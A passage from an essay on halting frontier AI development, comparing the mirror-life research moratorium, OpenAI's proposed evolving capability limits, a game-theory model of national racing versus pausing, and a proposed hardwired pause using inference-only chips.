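Ball has a point, even if he might not have stayed silent. A permanent ban can start as a moral declaration, with the details left for later, but a ban that evidence can end needs somebody to decide which experiments may produce the evidence, who may run them and how dangerous they may be. Thezvi thinks a reasonable version would barely have affected AI development for the next few years, but he wrote that in 2025, and companies have since moved much closer to what it would prohibit.

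One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Most hadn't when they were new. People came to accept cars, phones and IVF by using them, which a prohibition would prevent, so the second condition, public buy-in, is stricter than it looks. A supporter can reply, as defenders of the argument from consent do, that people could still have refused phones later but couldn't undo superintelligence.

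### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life because all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

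In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had wanted to create mirror organisms, warned in *Science* against creating them. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. The scientists couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species.

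"Confronting risks of mirror life" concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not pose extraordinary dangers. Normally a biologist may run an experiment unless somebody gives a good reason to stop it. This rule reverses the burden of proof, so whoever wants to make a mirror organism must first show that it is safe.

The rule applies even to bacteria that depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. Such bacteria might be safe when handled carefully, but once they existed, somebody else could fairly easily remove the safeguard. The evidence would therefore have to cover both how the original organism behaved and what others might do with it or the method. The same problem arises with an AI model if someone could steal its weights and retrain it.

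Much related research would stay legal under the proposal. Scientists could still build non-mirror artificial cells and make individual mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues would restrict a few steps just short of creating a mirror organism, such as making a complete mirror genome, and would review the restrictions regularly as new routes to one emerged.

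### Could anyone produce the evidence?

An expert meeting recorded in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) concluded: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being." If so, nobody can gather the evidence needed to lift the rule without breaking it.

That is a little too strong, because researchers can learn something from the parts by, for example, exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. Adamala and colleagues recommend such work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that some ordinary bacteria have "right-handed" amino acids in their outer coats and that the immune system can make antibodies against them. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist, though they stress that there is no evidence for it. Biologists can't grow an estimated 99% of microbes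 in the laboratory, and some of these might fail to grow because they need mirror-image nutrients. If anyone found a mirror microbe, the living world would evidently have coped with it so far.

But tests on parts of a mirror organism can confirm a danger more easily than they can rule one out. If immune cells ignored every mirror protein, people would have good reason to worry, but even if the cells recognised some, nobody would yet know how a whole organism would spread through a forest or an ocean. Evidence could in principle meet the condition, but it may be impossible to get strong enough evidence safely.

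Some scientists dispute the warning. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the biotechnologist Andy Ellington, who ranks mirror life "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, thinks mirror organisms lie far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. He wants to build mirror versions of ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins, because they could produce medicines more efficiently. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the *Science* paper, would stop short of building them, because she thinks the rest of the path to a mirror organism would then be fairly easy.

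Kevin Esvelt, who did much to start the warning, thinks a pause may need to last indefinitely. He says nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. Several of the 38 had wanted to make mirror organisms, so they had a reason to look for mistakes in the argument. That makes their agreement more impressive, though no one has observed the danger they warn about.

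In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND (2026) argue that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might also be the point when containment becomes impossible. On this view, governments may loosen the rule in response to evidence, but they should not wait for evidence before adopting it.

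So far scientists have kept to the halt. In 2025, two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Governments have been slower to act. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that a UNESCO committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium and that in July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. There is no binding global ban, and public funding rules don't cover most private laboratories.

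### Would the same burden of proof suit AI?

A columnist in Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives five reasons why the halt on mirror life has held:

1. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
2. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part.
3. The community was small enough to coordinate.
4. No state had staked its position on getting there first.
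5. The pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

He thinks AI fails on all five. That seems broadly right, although some AI pioneers have changed their minds about the field. His list explains why a halt on AI would be hard to get, but a rule can be justified even if the people it binds would resist it.

His other argument is that a reversed burden of proof is much harder to justify for frontier AI than for mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would bring hardly any benefit, because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways, so a mistaken ban would do little harm. Frontier AI speeds up medicine and biology, and it might cure cancer. If developers had to prove safety and no one could, people would go without those benefits until someone did.

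Imperiale and Casadevall's own test shows the difference. They ask whether an experiment addresses a problem that people need to solve to protect humanity from a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. Mirror organisms fail the first criterion because there are safer ways to make the same molecules. A frontier training run could meet it if the new model were likely to cure diseases that existing models can't. Researchers would still have trouble minimising the risks, as they do with mirror organisms.

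One answer is to reverse the burden only for the most dangerous systems, as the biologists did when they separated molecules from organisms. The Statement does this by prohibiting superintelligence and welcoming AI tools. But biologists have a natural boundary because a mirror protein can't copy itself, even if they argue about how far short of that boundary to stop. AI has no such boundary. A developer who trains a model to be somewhat better at drug research may also make it somewhat better at hacking. People would have to choose a number as the line, and they would have to keep arguing about what it should be.

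Unlike the biologists, AI developers can study weaker versions of the thing they fear. "Compelling evidence" is therefore a less hopeless condition for AI than for mirror life, provided that what researchers learn from weaker models still applies to stronger ones.

### A limit that moves with people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment grew, and as human abilities grew.

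The requirement that people remain in control stays fixed. Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, which is close to Aguirre's argument about the fern and General Motors. Although OpenAI aims to build superintelligence, they say it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. By that standard, proof of alignment alone would not be enough.

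It also makes part of the proposal puzzling. Better alignment is one of the things that would raise the limit, but it wouldn't solve the problem if the problem is that people can't follow what the system does. The proposed test for the first threshold fits the principle better, because it would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still monitor what a model does. Research could improve monitorability, and so could making the people who do the monitoring more capable.

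OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. At one in five, it would be 5, so a lower score is better. The company has published its own scores to start a shared record.

Perplexity is hard to fake with a few impressive demonstrations, and companies can compare their results if they use the same text. But the limit is supposed to be relative to people, and perplexity doesn't measure how a model compares with a person at planning a business or finding a flaw in software. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at such tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would need the other evaluations it would use alongside perplexity.

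Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI leaves it to "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Until somebody sets a number and appoints an enforcer, every company can judge for itself whether people are still in control, and a company about to release a profitable model would be a poor judge. Outsiders can't tell what would trigger either the promise never to build or Anthropic's promise to stop if it concludes that safe AI is impossible.

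### When a halt serves a country's own interest

Governments that wanted to win the race would put pressure on any of these rules. The usual objection to a halt is that each country gains by continuing, whatever the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that a country need not gain by continuing. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the institute that published the Statement, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

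In their model two countries compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. A country that races gets there faster but runs a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. A country that pauses works with maximum safety and runs no such risk. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − *W* if the rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1
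- −*C* for both countries if the winner loses control

Most models of arms races would cap *C* at the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues let it go higher, because extinction might be many times worse than victory is good.

Take two equally advanced countries and let the winner take everything, so that *W* = 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues chart, a country that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. Their formula then gives one country's expected payoff in each case:

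| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123*C* |
| It races | 0.695 − 0.123*C* | 0.425 − 0.150*C* |

If *C* is below about 1.6, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and a moratorium fails. If *C* is above about 8.9, each does better by pausing even if the other races. Between those values, each does better by matching the other, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. A moratorium becomes possible once governments think losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

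That figure falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, or if technological uncertainty is twice as high, because a country then gains less by cutting corners. It rises for a country that is far behind. If the leader would win 95% of even contests, it would pause even if the laggard raced, but the laggard won't join a pause unless *C* is at least 3.9. Whether there is a moratorium therefore depends on the laggard.

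Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries have set up. This is fairly weak evidence about *C*, since a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win. Their plainer essay about the model, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven), grants that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

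### What good news would do

If fear can make a moratorium serve a country's interest, reassurance can do the opposite. Roussel and colleagues keep the risk from racing at 15%, but their formula shows what happens as it falls. For two equal countries and *W* = 1, a joint pause is stable if

*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*B*)) / (2*r*) − 1

where *r* is the risk from racing and *B* is the racer's gain in speed. They set *B* equal to *r* divided by the level of uncertainty, here 0.1. A racer gains speed only by skimping on safety, so as the risk disappears, the advantage of racing disappears too. This has an odd consequence. However low the risk gets, the required *C* never goes above 4, so two governments that put it at 5 could keep to a joint pause whatever researchers discovered.

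That seems wrong for the kind of good news people hope for, which is a way to make *fast* training safe. A racer would then keep its full gain in speed and run less risk, so the last column of the table holds *B* at its original value of 1.5.

| Risk from racing | *C* needed if speed falls with risk | *C* needed if speed stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 6.8 |
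| 1% | 3.8 | 37.8 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. With the speed gain held constant, a joint pause is stable until the risk from racing falls to about 3.5%, and then both race. If they think losing control would be a hundred times as bad, the pause lasts until the risk falls to about 0.4%. A self-interested government therefore has its own risk threshold, and the risk could fall to that level long before it is low enough for someone who thinks 0.1% is too much to impose on people without asking them.

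Both countries in this calculation have the same information. In reality one would probably become optimistic first, and a pause that needs both to agree ends when either changes its mind. A company that wanted to resume training would only have to convince the more optimistic government.

In the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues model, both countries pause, but one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. They show that self-interest can support a conditional halt, but their model has no outcome in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. If a government thought superintelligence would make the world worse for everyone, however safe it was, that loss would reduce every payoff equally and wouldn't change any choice in the model.

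Suppose instead that a joint halt does prevent superintelligence, and that research has removed the danger completely. Two governments that want people to stay in control could still keep the halt on principle, because their reason for it doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is safe. Each would have to care more about human control than about the advantage of being first. But if one of them built superintelligence anyway, people in both countries would lose control, and the other government would gain little by continuing to hold back.

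Some principles would survive even that. The EU stopped buying seal products, even though others kept hunting seals, because many Europeans didn't want to take part. A country could likewise refuse to build superintelligence because it thought doing so was wrong, whatever its rivals did. But Europeans gave up very little by staying out of the seal trade, while a country without superintelligence might be at the mercy of whoever had it.

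A halt based on safety is therefore harder to maintain than one based on principle when new evidence about safety is reassuring. The reverse is true for most principles when a rival cheats. Governments could strengthen either kind of halt by making it hard to resume training quickly.

### A halt built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a *hardwired pause*. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making *inference-only* chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. People could keep using the AI they have, but training would stop for about ten years.

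The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and ASML depends on one German company for its mirrors. Governments would also have to find and register existing training chips, watch how their owners used them, and phase them out as the new ones arrived. Fithian thinks cheating on a useful scale would be hard to hide, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

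The hardware is the fixed part here. Each government would have to prove that it was keeping the agreement, but no one would have to prove anything about AI safety. The researchers study a case in which the United States and China both already want to pause, provided each can check on the other. They don't argue for any particular reason to pause, so the same pause could serve people who fear misalignment and people who object on principle.

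Three of the researchers write in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They argue that governments would hesitate to break the agreement because they might gain less by breaking it than they would lose when it collapsed. They admit that policymakers may lack patience, and that the developers of today's best models could become privileged monopolists unless somebody regulated them.

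A hardwired pause would be slow to lift, even after good evidence that training was safe. If researchers solved alignment in its fourth year, chip-makers would have to restart production and data centres would have to install the new chips before anyone could begin a frontier training run. The proposal allows "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and open work. Research there could produce evidence during the pause, but most of the world couldn't act on it for some time.

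The delay is useful if the good news turns out to be false. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a 10% risk falls by a fifth with each year of the halt, and a year's delay is as bad as half a percentage point of risk. After two years, researchers announce that they have eliminated the danger. If they are right, waiting eight more years does 4 points of harm without reducing the risk. If they are wrong, the risk is really 6.4%, and waiting until the tenth year cuts it to 1.1%, a reduction of 5.3 points for the same 4 points of harm. On these numbers, a pause that can't end early is better only if more than three in four such announcements are wrong.

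With Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 points a year instead, eight years of waiting does only 0.8 points of harm, so the rigid pause is better if more than about 15% of the announcements are wrong. An error rate of 15% would not be surprising, because companies would be lobbying from the start to get their training chips back.
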